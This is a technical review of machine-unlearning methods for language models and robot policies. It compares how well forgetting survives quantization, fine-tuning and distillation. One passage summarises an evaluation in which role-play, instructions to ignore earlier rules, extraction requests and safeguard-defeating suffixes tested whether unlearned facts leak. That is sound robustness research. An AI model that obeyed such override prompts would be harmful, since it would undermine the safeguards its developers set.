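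### Quantization and prompt tests of the two methods

VLA-Forget's forgetting score fell by 5 points under 4-bit quantization, from 93 to 88. Gradient ascent lost 13 points, SalUn 11, NPO 8 and SSD 6. The abstract's claim of 55% less recovery matches the comparison with SalUn. SSD, which uses no divergence penalty, lost only one point more than VLA-Forget, although it had forgotten less to begin with. The quantization table has no scores for retained tasks or for a quantized copy of the original policy, which makes it hard to tell restored behaviour from general damage.

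FOM-UL's memorization score rose from 1.24 in full precision to 2.04 with eight bits and 2.44 with four. The paper compares it with SURE, a method from Zhang and colleagues that uses a large learning rate on the most relevant parts of the model. The score for SURE combined with NPO rose from 1.60 in full precision to 2.42 with four bits. FOM-UL therefore lost its advantage in memorization at four bits, though it kept somewhat higher utility, at 2.04 against 1.80. Elsewhere the paper gives FOM-UL's residual memorization at four bits as 1.22%, which does not match its table.

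SURE has no mismatch loss, so a method evidently doesn't need one to reach this level of robustness. *Forgetting Only What Matters* attributes FOM-UL's robustness mainly to its choice of layers, which concentrates larger edits in fewer places. It reports that 5.6% of FOM-UL's edited weights moved by at least half a rounding gap, compared with 2.8% for SURE and 0.7% for gradient ascent. It also reports that FOM-UL's median edit was 1.18 times half a gap. Within a single layer, a median above 1 would mean that at least half the weights had moved by half a gap or more, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.6%.

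Some evidence suggests that separating the unlearned model's outputs from the original's can help against rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) adds a loss that penalises the unlearned model until its logits differ from the original's by a set margin, and reports substantially less recovery at four bits. This loss resembles a mismatch loss, except that it stops once the margin is reached. *QUAIL* does not test the KL penalties in VLA-Forget or FOM-UL.

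The adversarial prompts combined TOFU questions with role-play, instructions to ignore earlier rules, direct requests to extract text, and suffixes designed to defeat safeguards. A response counted as a leak if its overlap with the forgotten answer exceeded 0.30. FOM-UL leaked on 11.6% of these prompts, SURE with NPO on 16.5%, and LUNAR on 19.8%. FOM-UL already leaked on 8.7% of ordinary prompts, so the attacks added about three percentage points. These results suggest that its forgetting does not depend heavily on how a question is worded. But the weights stayed fixed, so this test doesn't measure what further training would recover.

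### Why fine-tuning needs its own test

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, because it needs no special prompts or further optimisation on the forget set. Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby allowed value regardless of the effect on the forgotten behaviour, whereas fine-tuning on forgotten examples trains the weights towards that behaviour. An edit can therefore be too large for rounding to undo but still easy to reverse by fine-tuning.

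In the toy model with a hundred facts, rounding would leave the closed gate at zero, so a quantized copy would still fail on every fact, even though a single training step partly reopens the gate. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Yi-6B, which recovered after fine-tuning but not after 4-bit rounding.

A method can be designed to pass the quantization test. After training, Sadhu and colleagues enlarge small edits in selected layers so that they are likely to cross a rounding boundary. This addresses rounding, but fine-tuning may still easily reverse the larger edits.

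The published tests of the two mismatch losses cover the following ground.

| Test | VLA-Forget | FOM-UL |
|---|---|---|
| Removing only the mismatch loss | Yes, in full precision | No clearly defined test |
| Varying the mismatch weight | Yes, in full precision | No |
| Quantizing the full method | Yes | Yes |
| Quantizing a version without the mismatch loss | No | No |
| Fine-tuning to recover forgotten behaviour | No | No |

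The ethics appendix of *Forgetting Only What Matters* recommends testing unlearned models under adapter-based fine-tuning before release, but the paper reports no such test. No later work appears to have measured the effect of either penalty on its own in a relearning test.

For VLA-Forget, Ranjan and Polyzou have already trained policies with and without the mismatch loss. The next step would be to fine-tune both on some of the forgotten scenes, with the same data and number of steps, and measure how often the unwanted action returns in scenes left out of that training. The two policies should start with similar levels of forgetting and task success, because otherwise a difference in recovery could reflect how strongly each had unlearned.

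## Is moving further from the original model the right goal?

Another objection to a mismatch loss, besides the missing relearning tests, is that it rewards distance from the original model without specifying where the model should end up. A reference model retrained without the forgotten data lies at a finite distance from the original, and on many forgotten inputs the two barely differ. Several recent methods therefore choose the predictions a model should make on forgotten inputs and train it towards those, instead of maximizing distance.

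### Going past the reference

Suppose an unlearned model exactly matches the retrained reference. In the four-token example, the original probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. If the reference probabilities are 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, the forward KL is only 0.36 nats. Ascent on the forward KL changes each logit in proportion to the current probability minus the original one, and these differences are −0.40, +0.20, +0.11 and +0.09. The model would therefore move away from the reference unless another loss or early stopping prevented it.

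Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, use the term over-unlearning for an algorithm that keeps going after the knowledge is gone. On the MUSE benchmark, they tracked the KL divergence between unlearned models and the benchmark's reference models. NPO did almost nothing at first, then unlearned briefly, then collapsed, so a good result depended on stopping at the right moment.

Overshooting can also reveal what a model has forgotten, as happened with SCRUB before its rewind. *PURGE* (Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) tested three forget objectives within the same method, each used to make a ResNet-18 image classifier forget one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. An attacker then tried to tell forgotten training images from unseen images of the same class. The attack score is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, so 0.5 means guessing. *PURGE* also compared the network's internal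 features on the forgotten class with those of the original network and of a retrained one.

| Forget objective | Attack score | Similarity to original features | Distance from retrained features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.250 | 0.84 | 102 |
| Average prediction on retained data | 0.496 | 0.74 | 196 |
| Uniform distribution | 0.469 | 0.43 | 413 |

A score of 0.25 is no better for privacy than 0.75, because an attacker who reverses the ranking is right three times out of four. Gradient ascent had presumably raised the loss on those images above the loss on unseen ones.

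The ranking is different when the objectives are compared by features. The further an objective moved the features from those of the original network, the further they ended up from those of the retrained one. Gradient ascent came closest to the retrained network, possibly because it changed the features least. In the main ablation, the network still recognised 53% of test images from the forgotten class after ascent. The paper doesn't report how far the original network's features were from the retrained network's, so all three objectives may have increased that distance. Most of the paper's results also come from a single random seed.

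The third part of the objection is that moving away from the original model doesn't specify what the model should do instead. A language model that moves far enough away may produce gibberish, which is usually harmless, but a robot policy has to output some action. The reverse KL in VLA-Forget rewards the least likely action most, and that action might swing the arm into the table. The demonstrations of the robot's other tasks constrain what it does in other scenes, but the mismatch loss doesn't favor reaching for the blue cup over any other departure from reaching for the red one.

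Matching a retrained reference matters when someone asks a company to delete their data. It matters much less when a developer wants a model to stop explaining how to make a weapon, since nobody needs to hide that the developer removed this ability. *Negative Preference Optimization* accepts that crude answers may be tolerable when the only aim is to prevent undesirable content, and Yao and colleagues accepted blank space as output. One could reasonably argue, then, that overshoot is acceptable if the behaviour does not return.

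The reply therefore depends on whether moving further from the original model makes unlearning more durable. Some earlier results suggest that it can. Hu and colleagues found that longer unlearning made book titles harder to recover, and Xu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate prevented recovery altogether. But the model in Xu and colleagues' study also lost its performance on the retain set, so that result doesn't show that unlearning can be durable and still leave a useful model.

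### NPO and the KL on the forget set

An appendix to *Negative Preference Optimization* provides the most direct evidence against maximising the divergence. It tracks the forward KL on the forget set during unlearning with several methods.

The first experiment is small enough for every result to be compared with a retrained reference model. It uses 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples, each with 16 input numbers and one of two labels. The classifier passes the inputs through 128 fixed random units and learns only the final weights. In one version the forget and retain inputs form separate clusters, and in the other they overlap. Each method ran for 2,000 steps, and the results are averages over five runs.

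In the version with separate clusters, the original model started 1.70 nats from the retrained reference on the forget set, measured as KL(retrained || original). Within 1,200 steps, every method had cut this to less than 0.005 except the one that trained on coin-flip labels for the forget set and ordinary labels for the retain set. Gradient ascent therefore reached, or nearly reached, the reference's predictions on forgotten inputs. After about 1,200 steps, however, it diverged too far from the original, and its predictions on the retain set drifted away from the reference's. The coin-flip method diverged too little. The best combinations of forgetting and retention came at intermediate divergences.

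The second experiment also tracks forward KL, this time in the TOFU test with 20 authors to forget, where NPO with a retain loss had come closest to the retrained reference. The KL exploded under gradient ascent, with or without a retain loss, but under NPO it grew slowly and levelled off at a moderate value. *Negative Preference Optimization* concludes that this divergence may be a poor objective to maximise, criticising a 2023 method by Jiaao Chen and Diyi Yang that combined gradient ascent with a maximised KL on the forget set and two terms to protect the retain set. VLA-Forget combines much the same components.

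This evidence is suggestive but indirect. None of the methods in the comparison maximised the divergence, so a moderate value may only be a sign of stable training. A run that used a capped divergence as a loss might do well. The experiments also measure success by resemblance to the retrained reference, which favours moderate divergence almost by definition. They include no fine-tuning after unlearning, so they don't test the claim that a larger divergence makes behaviour harder to recover.

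In the TOFU experiment, raising the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general ability, which helps explain why moderation worked. Forgetting got worse only when the weight was raised further, towards 5. The suggested explanation is that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. A retrained model would also answer a question about an unknown author in a fluent sentence with the wrong name, so most of the answer should stay close to the original model's.

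### Choosing a destination

Methods with a chosen target replace "away from the original" with "towards q", where q is some distribution over tokens or classes. If training minimises KL(q || current), the gradient for each logit is

p_i − q_i

This is zero when the model reaches the target, and its magnitude never exceeds 1. The loss cannot fall below zero. Unlike in gradient ascent, the updates get smaller as the model approaches the target. The difficulty is choosing q.

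**The uniform distribution.** Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, reverse the usual approach and specify only what to keep. The model generates its own text, and training flattens its predictions on that text while ordinary fine-tuning preserves one domain, such as medicine. For text x of length T and a vocabulary of V tokens, the forget loss is

E[ln p(x)] = KL(current || uniform) − T ln V

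with the average taken over text that the current model generates. Its minimum is −T ln V, where every token is equally likely. In the four-token example, each probability becomes 0.25, so the last token rises from 0.01.

This suppresses harmful answers very effectively. With OLMo-2-7B and medicine as the domain to keep, the success rate of jailbreak prompts fell from between 27% and 29% to at most 0.3%, partly because the system replaces near-uniform outputs with a fixed refusal. But the model also loses most of its other abilities, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to less than 1%. Sasaki and colleagues recommend the method only for specialised models.

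**Average predictions on retained data.** Jawandhia and colleagues object that ordinary trained networks rarely produce a uniform distribution, which makes it easy to detect. PURGE uses the average of the original network's predictions over the retain set R:

q = (1/|R|) Σ original(x), summed over x in R

They describe this as the network's natural pattern of confusion. But the network classifies nearly all the retained training images correctly, so the average should mostly reflect how common each class is. In CIFAR-10, with nine equally common classes left, the average is about one ninth for each and almost zero for the forgotten class. It differs from the uniform distribution mainly by leaving out that class. The target is also the same for every image, whereas a network retrained without aeroplanes would probably mistake one for a bird or a ship more often than for a frog.

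The paper argues that if the outputs are within a KL divergence of ε from the target, the attack score differs from 0.5 by at most some multiple of √ε. The argument depends on unseen images of the class getting nearly the same outputs. An average score near 0.5 can also hide large deviations in both directions. On a set of tissue images, scores for individual classes ranged from 0.37 to 0.61.

To protect the retain set, PURGE removes the conflicting component of the gradient whenever a forget update would raise the retain loss. It also stops when accuracy on the forgotten class falls to chance or when the retain loss exceeds a set limit. Even so, the unlearned network's accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set was 84.5%, compared with 92.5% for a retrained network.

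**Random retained classes.** Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, give each forgotten image a random target. Their method, SAFER, draws a number r_i between 0 and 1 for every retained class and sets

q_i = r_i / Σ_j r_j

while forgotten classes get zero. The purpose is to keep the logit of the correct class below the highest of the others. Over many draws, every retained class gets the same average share. Unless the network memorises the random numbers for each image, it will therefore learn something close to PURGE's target. The loss has a floor here too, but the forgotten class can only approach a probability of zero, never reach it. Its gradient fades along the way because p_i − 0 is just p_i.

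**The original prediction with one token lowered.** UNDIAL stays closest to the original model. It subtracts a constant γ from the logit of each token to forget, and trains the model towards the result:

q = softmax(original logits − γ e_y)

With γ = 3, the four probabilities in the example become 0.10, 0.60, 0.27 and 0.03. With γ = 10, the first falls to nearly zero and the other three divide the rest in their original proportions. The target doesn't change during training because it comes from a frozen copy of the model.

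This fixes the distance in advance. If the original probability of the token is o, the forward KL from the original to the target is

γo + ln(1 − o + o exp(−γ))

or about 1.0 nats in the example with γ = 3. A developer can choose this distance before training starts. It still takes some care, because a token that the model has memorised with a probability of 0.99 keeps 0.83 when γ is 3 and remains the most likely answer. With γ = 10 it drops to less than 0.005.

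Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo had memorised. They measured how much of a passage the model reproduced in three-token sequences, and used MAUVE to score the quality of its general writing. UNDIAL with γ = 10 reduced the reproduction score from the original model's 0.202 to 0.019, and MAUVE from 0.718 to 0.450. Raising γ to 30 changed little, with scores of 0.013 and 0.437, as expected once the target has almost stopped changing. NPO at its stronger setting scored 0.038 on reproduction but only 0.026 on MAUVE.

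As with gradient ascent, though, the runner-up gains the most probability, even if it is a paraphrase of the forgotten answer.

**A fixed refusal.** JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose, trains a language model to answer "No idea". It repeats the phrase to match the length of the original answer, and at each position minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence

½ KL(current || M) + ½ KL(q || M)

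where q puts all the probability on the next token of the refusal and M is the midpoint of the two distributions. A second term uses the same divergence to hold predictions on the retain set near the original ones.

The bound of ln 2 per token is only part of the appeal. Let k be the probability the model gives to the refusal token. The total size of the gradient over all logits is 2(1 − k) for the ordinary KL(q || current), and

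k(1 − k) ln[(1 + k)/k]

for the Jensen–Shannon version. At the start, a model might give "No" a probability of 0.001 in reply to a factual question. The first expression is then about 2.0 and the second about 0.007. At k = 0.5 they are 1.0 and 0.27. JensUn starts gently, while the retain term is also near zero, and so avoids the early damage that Singh and colleagues observed with the KL version.

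A model that refuses to answer doesn't behave like a retrained model, which would guess. Refusals can also reveal what a developer removed, since the model answers questions about neighbouring subjects normally. Singh and colleagues prefer refusals because they don't want a model to replace a forgotten fact with an invented one. The refusals spread slightly beyond the forgotten topics. About 4% of answers to retained questions were refusals or broken text, as were 9% of those on subjects close to one forgotten topic, the Cod Wars, which were fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

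For the robot, the choice of target affects safety. A uniform distribution over action tokens would make it move randomly, and an average over other tasks could make just as little sense in front of two cups. Lowering one action's logit could favour a neighbouring token that encodes almost the same grasp. The nearest equivalent of "No idea" would be an action that holds the arm still, if stopping is safe. If demonstrations of the right behaviour exist, the recorded movement towards the blue cup is a better target than any of these, and ordinary training can use it directly.

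### Does a chosen target resist fine-tuning?

Singh and colleagues test this most thoroughly. Their forget set contains 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned these facts in pretraining, so the test avoids the doubts about TOFU, whose facts are taught after pretraining. A fact counted as remembered if the model answered correctly in *any* of 30 versions of the question, half of which were preceded by retained questions and answers. The original model remembered 76% of the facts by this standard.

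They unlearned for 200 or 400 steps, then fine-tuned every model for 600 steps with a batch size of 16. One set had 200 questions and answers on unrelated general knowledge. The other was the retain set, with 400 questions about related subjects such as other space missions and eruptions. Neither set contained the unlearned questions. The table shows the percentage of unlearned facts that each model recalled.

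| Method | Unlearning steps | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated facts | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| Gradient difference | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| KL to the refusal | 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| KL to the refusal | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

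After 400 steps, JensUn had barely recovered. It also preserved the quality of the model's general answers, which a judge preferred to the original's 53% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 38% for the KL version and 15% for gradient difference. Singh and colleagues also adapted a variant of NPO designed to resist relearning, but couldn't get it to work well on this dataset, where it went from 15% to 58%.

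The KL version is the most informative comparison because it trains towards the same refusal as JensUn, yet half of the facts came back. Training towards a refusal is evidently not enough to prevent recovery. The difference between the two runs may not be due to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because their settings also differed. JensUn used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the KL version 3 × 10⁻⁶, and JensUn gave its forget loss twice the weight. Gradient difference used the same learning rate as JensUn and recovered to 53%, so the learning rate can't explain everything. Comparing the two divergences at matched settings would show how much the choice between them matters.

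The drop from 23% to 3% with longer unlearning suggests another explanation, which is that the extra training steps may make the forgetting last. A loss with a floor allows those steps without ruining the model. However, longer training had no similar effect with the other methods in the table.

Harder tests gave the attacker some of the forgotten questions. Fine-tuning on two of the five subjects brought back 3 of the 60 facts about the other three after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In tests on the 20 Salem questions alone, 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on 2 questions restored none of the other 18 facts, training on 5 restored 1 of the other 15, and training on 10 restored 1 of the other 10. Recovery was much higher in Deeb and Roger's tests on pretrained facts, but they fine-tuned on a larger share of the facts and used multiple-choice questions.

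The Salem samples are so small that one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%. These harder tests also have no baselines, so they don't show how RMU or gradient difference would have done. As with any held-out test, low recovery can mean that the model suppresses each fact separately. Still, among the methods with a chosen target, JensUn has by far the best developer-reported relearning results.

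Exclusive Unlearning failed a much milder test. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned a treated model on 400 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. So little ordinary data could hardly have taught the model to give dangerous answers, so they conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. They recommend it only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. A uniform distribution is about as far as a model's predictions can get from confident text, but the harmful behaviour still came back. This is a counterexample to the idea that drastically changing a model's outputs makes forgetting durable.

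Park and colleagues tested a different kind of recovery, in which unlearning more classes restores a network's accuracy on classes it had already forgotten. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, they removed three classes at a time over three rounds. Gradient ascent cut accuracy on the first three classes to 16%, but it rose to 69% after the second round. Ascent on the new classes probably contributed to this recovery, because it raises the logits of all other classes, including those already forgotten. SAFER kept accuracy on previously forgotten classes at zero throughout.

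SCRUB also did well here, with accuracy on the first group at 1.3% after the first round and 2.0% after the second. This is one of the few favourable results for a divergence penalty under further training. But the test is gentler than the one by Yoon and colleagues that SCRUB failed, because the later rounds train on retained images that never carry a forgotten label.

SAFER was less stable on a face dataset where the network predicts age groups and each request removes 20 people. All the age groups remain in the retain set, so the random target no longer gives the correct answer zero probability. After the first round, accuracy on the forgotten people was 72%. After the third, accuracy on all previously forgotten people was 79%, compared with 67% for a retrained network. The main experiments do not include a test that fine-tunes SAFER on forgotten examples.

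Dong and colleagues call UNDIAL robust because it stays stable when the forget set grows, unlearning requests arrive in sequence, or training runs longer. Resistance to fine-tuning is a different property, and other researchers have since tested both UNDIAL and JensUn for it. The PURGE paper has no relearning test, so its near-ideal attack score applies only to the network before any further training.

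## If the outputs look right, is the forgetting secure?

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that forgetting can be insecure even when a model's outputs look right. They fine-tuned models that knew the forget data until the models predicted text almost exactly as a retrained reference did. The reference's outputs look like the ideal target for unlearning because it has never had the forgotten knowledge. When the researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back in the fine-tuned models, it returned much faster than the reference could learn it.

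### Matching a model that never learned

Lee and colleagues call the retrained reference an oracle and the procedure oracle matching. They pretrained all the models themselves, using scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2 architecture, so they knew exactly what data each one had been trained on.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
| Skill to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
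| Skill to forget | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training data | 1 billion tokens each of English and Korean | All four operations, mixed with English text |
| Reference's training data | The English half | Addition and subtraction, with more English text |
| Data for relearning | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model to minimise KL(reference || current) on both retain and forget data.
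2. Train a second network of the same size on the same objective, starting from random weights.
3. Fine-tune both of these students, and the reference itself, on the forget data for 500 steps.

The matching used one pass through the pretraining data for language and 1,000 steps for arithmetic, as many steps as the original model's training. The KL divergence approached zero for both students.

For the relearning test, Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates, measured performance every five steps and kept the best result at each point. The student that started as the original model relearned the forgotten skill quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned it slowly, at about the same rate as the reference. The order of relearning speeds was the same at every learning rate.

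The second student controls for the possibility that small remaining differences in the outputs gave the first student a head start. It also learned by copying and ended up with a similarly small divergence, but it had no head start. The main difference between the two was their starting weights.

The last-layer formula for gradient ascent shows how this can happen. Ordinary fine-tuning only reverses the formula's sign, so the effect of one training example on another input still depends on the model's predictions and on how much the two inputs' features overlap. Matching the reference's predictions does not constrain those features. If a network still has useful features for Korean words, each correction carries over to many other Korean sentences, while a network without them has to learn them first. In the shared-gate toy model, which is an extreme case, two models with identical outputs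 respond completely differently to the same training step.

This counts against any guarantee that rests on output divergence alone. The matched student and the reference make nearly the same predictions on the forget set, so their outputs are about equally far from the original model's, and a mismatch loss would give them nearly the same score. No threshold on that score could separate the model that relearns quickly from the one that doesn't.

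The models in the experiment are tiny, and the forgotten skills are broad and took up a large part of training. Removing a few facts from a large model might go differently. Still, these two tasks are enough to show that matched outputs don't guarantee secure forgetting, because a guarantee has to hold in every case.

Lee draws a stronger conclusion in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Lee argues that networks don't store capabilities as separate modules, because the same weights support many behaviours, so fine-tuning can easily restore a suppressed behaviour by reconnecting it to mechanisms that are still there. Lee suspects that no method can remove knowledge from a trained network both robustly and with little compute. The experiments are consistent with this, but they test only particular ways of fine-tuning, and Lee acknowledges having no formal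 argument for why knowledge must remain easy to recover from unlearned weights.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

The result for the student with random starting weights also suggests a remedy. Developers rarely have a retrained reference to copy, but they can apply unlearning to a model with little compute and then use that model as the teacher for a new network. Training one network to reproduce another's output probabilities is called distillation, and Lee and colleagues call the combination Unlearn-and-Distill.

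They tried it with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which pushes predictions on the forget set towards a uniform distribution. The forgetting looked drastic before distillation. In a hundred steps, gradient difference raised the average loss on Korean from 3.5 nats to about 35, a probability below one in a thousand trillion for the correct token. Uniform guessing over Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of only about 12.5. The loss on English barely moved, from 4.9 to 5.1. The unlearned model still relearned Korean quickly.

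Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh network made relearning much slower for all three methods on both tasks. In some cases it was nearly as slow as in a model trained on filtered data. The new network was trained only on the teacher's outputs, and matching those outputs required little of the hidden skill.

But the teacher's outputs have to hide the skill well. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic. Its teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt. A student can presumably reconstruct part of a skill from what the teacher's predictions still reveal.

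Distilling the new network took as many training steps as training the original, so the method saved no computing power over retraining on filtered data, but it needed far less labelling. Filtering requires checking the whole pretraining corpus for unwanted material, while the unlearning step used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the corpus. Developers who already distil large models into smaller ones could add an unlearning step beforehand with little extra effort.

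A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is a set of random weights, β scales the noise and α sets the amount of damage. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the student is a new network. Distillation then continues until the student regains 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or has seen the pretraining data once.

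More damage slowed relearning, but repairing it took more computing power. On the language task, the gain in robustness was roughly proportional to the computing power used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. On arithmetic, a meaningful gain required an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power.

UNDO worked less well on an existing model. Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, but could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the number used in pretraining. With α = 0.6, accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 55% to 25%, the level of guessing. They settled for α = 0.25, which left accuracy at 49%. This slowed relearning, but the trade-off between forgetting and general ability was about the same as for other methods. They blame the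 short distillation, which is plausible, since the small models had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data to recover from α = 0.6.

### Where fourteen methods stop

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* starts from a different suspicion, that unlearned models relearn easily because their outputs never get as far as the reference's. It measures this with the answer margin. For a token in the correct answer,

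margin = ln p(correct token) − ln p(strongest alternative)

In the four-token example, the original model gives the target 0.70 and its strongest alternative 0.20, so the margin is 1.25. If the retrained reference gives the target 0.30 and its strongest alternative 0.40, the margin is −0.29.

For each answer, the study takes the margin at the position where the model's prediction is most spread out, because even a retrained reference predicts an answer's routine words confidently. It then averages these margins over the forget set and subtracts the reference's average. A positive gap means the unlearned model still favours the correct token more, on average, than a model never trained on the forget set.

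The study covers fourteen methods: gradient difference, RMU, PDU (which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem), NPO with seven hardened variants, SimNPO, UNDIAL and JensUn. Each had removed twenty TOFU authors from Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The gap was positive in 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size. In the smallest model, the reference's average margin was −4.01, and the methods ended between −2.33 and −0.14. The paper calls this pattern the margin cliff. The one exception was gradient difference at 8 billion parameters, which ended half a nat below the reference, but that model had also lost much of its knowledge of real authors and world facts.

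The cliff is less clear on other data. On MUSE's news articles, eleven of thirteen methods finished within 1.1 nats of the reference.

In the small relearning test, the attacker fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on 20 of the 400 forgotten question-and-answer pairs and then asks questions from the rest. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply in the same order. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the fourteen methods scored between 0.34 and 0.58 after the attack, with an average of 0.41. The seven hardened variants of NPO also averaged 0.41, while plain NPO scored 0.35.

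An average of 0.41 may not indicate substantial recovery, because TOFU answers contain many stock phrases that a model can produce even if it stores no facts about the author. In *Cascade* (2026), another study of TOFU, retrained references score between 0.39 and 0.44 on the forget set without any attack. The two studies may compute the score differently, so the comparison is rough. A better baseline would be the score of the study's own reference after the same fine-tuning, but *Crossing the Margin Cliff* does not report it.

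Some of the recovery was clearly real. After unlearning with gradient difference, a model asked for the name of an author born in Taipei answered "Chen Wei". After the attack, which fine-tuned it on 20 other questions, it gave the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. A model that had never seen this invented author could hardly have guessed the name.

Other models had little to recover because they had forgotten little. Before the attack, the average of four measures of remaining memory, where lower is better, was 0.89 for the NPO variant CRNPO and 0.71 for JensUn, compared with 0.30 for plain NPO. JensUn's limited forgetting probably explains why it did badly here, with a score of 0.45, whereas Singh and colleagues had reported very little recovery. Their JensUn models had forgotten nearly everything before testing.

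### Why training might stop early

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* attributes the positive gap to forget gradients that fade too soon. NPO and JensUn both push less as a token becomes unlikely, while the retain loss keeps pushing the other way because about 44% of the word pairs in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Training settles where the two forces balance, which may be well above the reference.

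This explanation does not cover four of the fourteen methods. The gradients of gradient difference, RMU and PDU don't fade as the token becomes less likely, and UNDIAL's gradient vanishes when the model reaches its softened target rather than when the token's probability nears zero. These four methods still stopped above the reference in eleven of their twelve combinations, so fading gradients can't fully explain why methods stop there.

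The paper's theorem doesn't supply the missing argument. Its first step is sound. If the correct token has probability p, the strongest alternative has probability at most 1 − p, so the margin is at least ln[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds of the correct token. But the theorem then assumes that the retain loss keeps the average log-odds above some floor, and if that floor is higher than the reference's margin, a positive gap follows immediately. Direct measurements of the log-odds confirm the gap in 34 of the 42 combinations, but they don't show that the retain loss caused the models to stop where they did.

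The paper also argues that longer training wouldn't help, because more steps don't move the point where the forces balance. This argument applies only to models that have reached that point, and the CRNPO and JensUn models retained so much of what they were meant to forget that it is doubtful they had.

### Margin Calibration

The proposed fix is Margin Calibration, 80 further training steps on an already unlearned model. It keeps the original method's loss running and adds two terms:

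original loss + hinge + 0.05 × KL(reference || current)

Let d be the current model's margin at a token minus the reference's margin at the same token. The hinge is the average over answer tokens of

(1/κ) ln[1 + exp(κd)]

with κ = 5. Its slope with respect to d is 1/(1 + exp(−κd)), which is 0.993 when the current margin is one nat above the reference's, 0.5 when the two are equal and 0.007 when it is one nat below. The push therefore depends on the distance to the reference and doesn't fade just because the token has become rare.

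The margin is also the difference between two logits, because the softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum. The hinge therefore lowers the correct token's logit and raises the strongest alternative's by the same amount. Gradient ascent also raises the strongest alternative's logit more than any other.

The KL term applies to Alpaca instructions unrelated to TOFU. It keeps the model's general behaviour close to the reference's, which is the opposite of what a mismatch loss is meant to do. In an ablation on five methods, training with the hinge but not the KL term gave a score of 0.157 after the attack and a utility score of 0.091. Adding the KL term raised these to 0.184 and 0.149. The KL term made the model more useful, but there is no sign that it made the forgetting more durable.

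Margin Calibration lowered the score after the 20-example attack for all fourteen methods, from an average of 0.41 to 0.18. The table shows seven of these methods in the 1-billion-parameter model. Utility, which combines several measures of performance outside the forget set, averaged 0.27 across the fourteen methods before calibration.

| Method | Gap before | Gap after | ROUGE-L after attack, before calibration | ROUGE-L after attack, with calibration | Utility with calibration |
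|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | +1.7 | −91 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| RMU | +2.8 | −82 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| NPO | +2.0 | −4.0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | +3.4 | −43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| CRNPO | +3.8 | −0.9 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| UNDIAL | +3.9 | +1.8 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| JensUn | +3.5 | −73 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The name is misleading because most of these models end up far from the reference. Calibration moved the average gap across the fourteen methods from +2.8 to −30.8 nats, about eleven times as far from the reference and on the other side. CRNPO and RSNPO, another NPO variant, came within about one nat of the reference, but their utility fell to 0.04 and 0.07.

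Average utility fell from 0.27 to 0.11. Larger models lost less general knowledge. In models with 3 or 8 billion parameters, eleven of the fourteen methods changed MMLU accuracy by no more than three percentage points. But three methods reduced accuracy close to guessing in the smallest model, and JensUn reduced it from 67% to 24% in the largest.

This damage makes the drop in recovery hard to interpret. A score of 0.18 is less than half what retrained references score in *Cascade* without any attack, so the calibrated models were failing to produce even the routine wording of an answer. Plain gradient ascent scored even lower in the ablation, at 0.04, and its utility was zero.

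The hinge probably contributes to this by suppressing stock phrases. Both the unlearned model and the reference predict these confidently, so d is near zero, where the hinge still acts at half strength. The study tested a correction that weakens the hinge on tokens the reference predicts confidently. It raised utility from 0.21 to 0.29 for NPO and from 0.04 to 0.11 for CRNPO, and the score after the attack rose by no more than 0.04. For gradient difference and SimNPO, whose own forget losses were still active, the correction reduced utility further.

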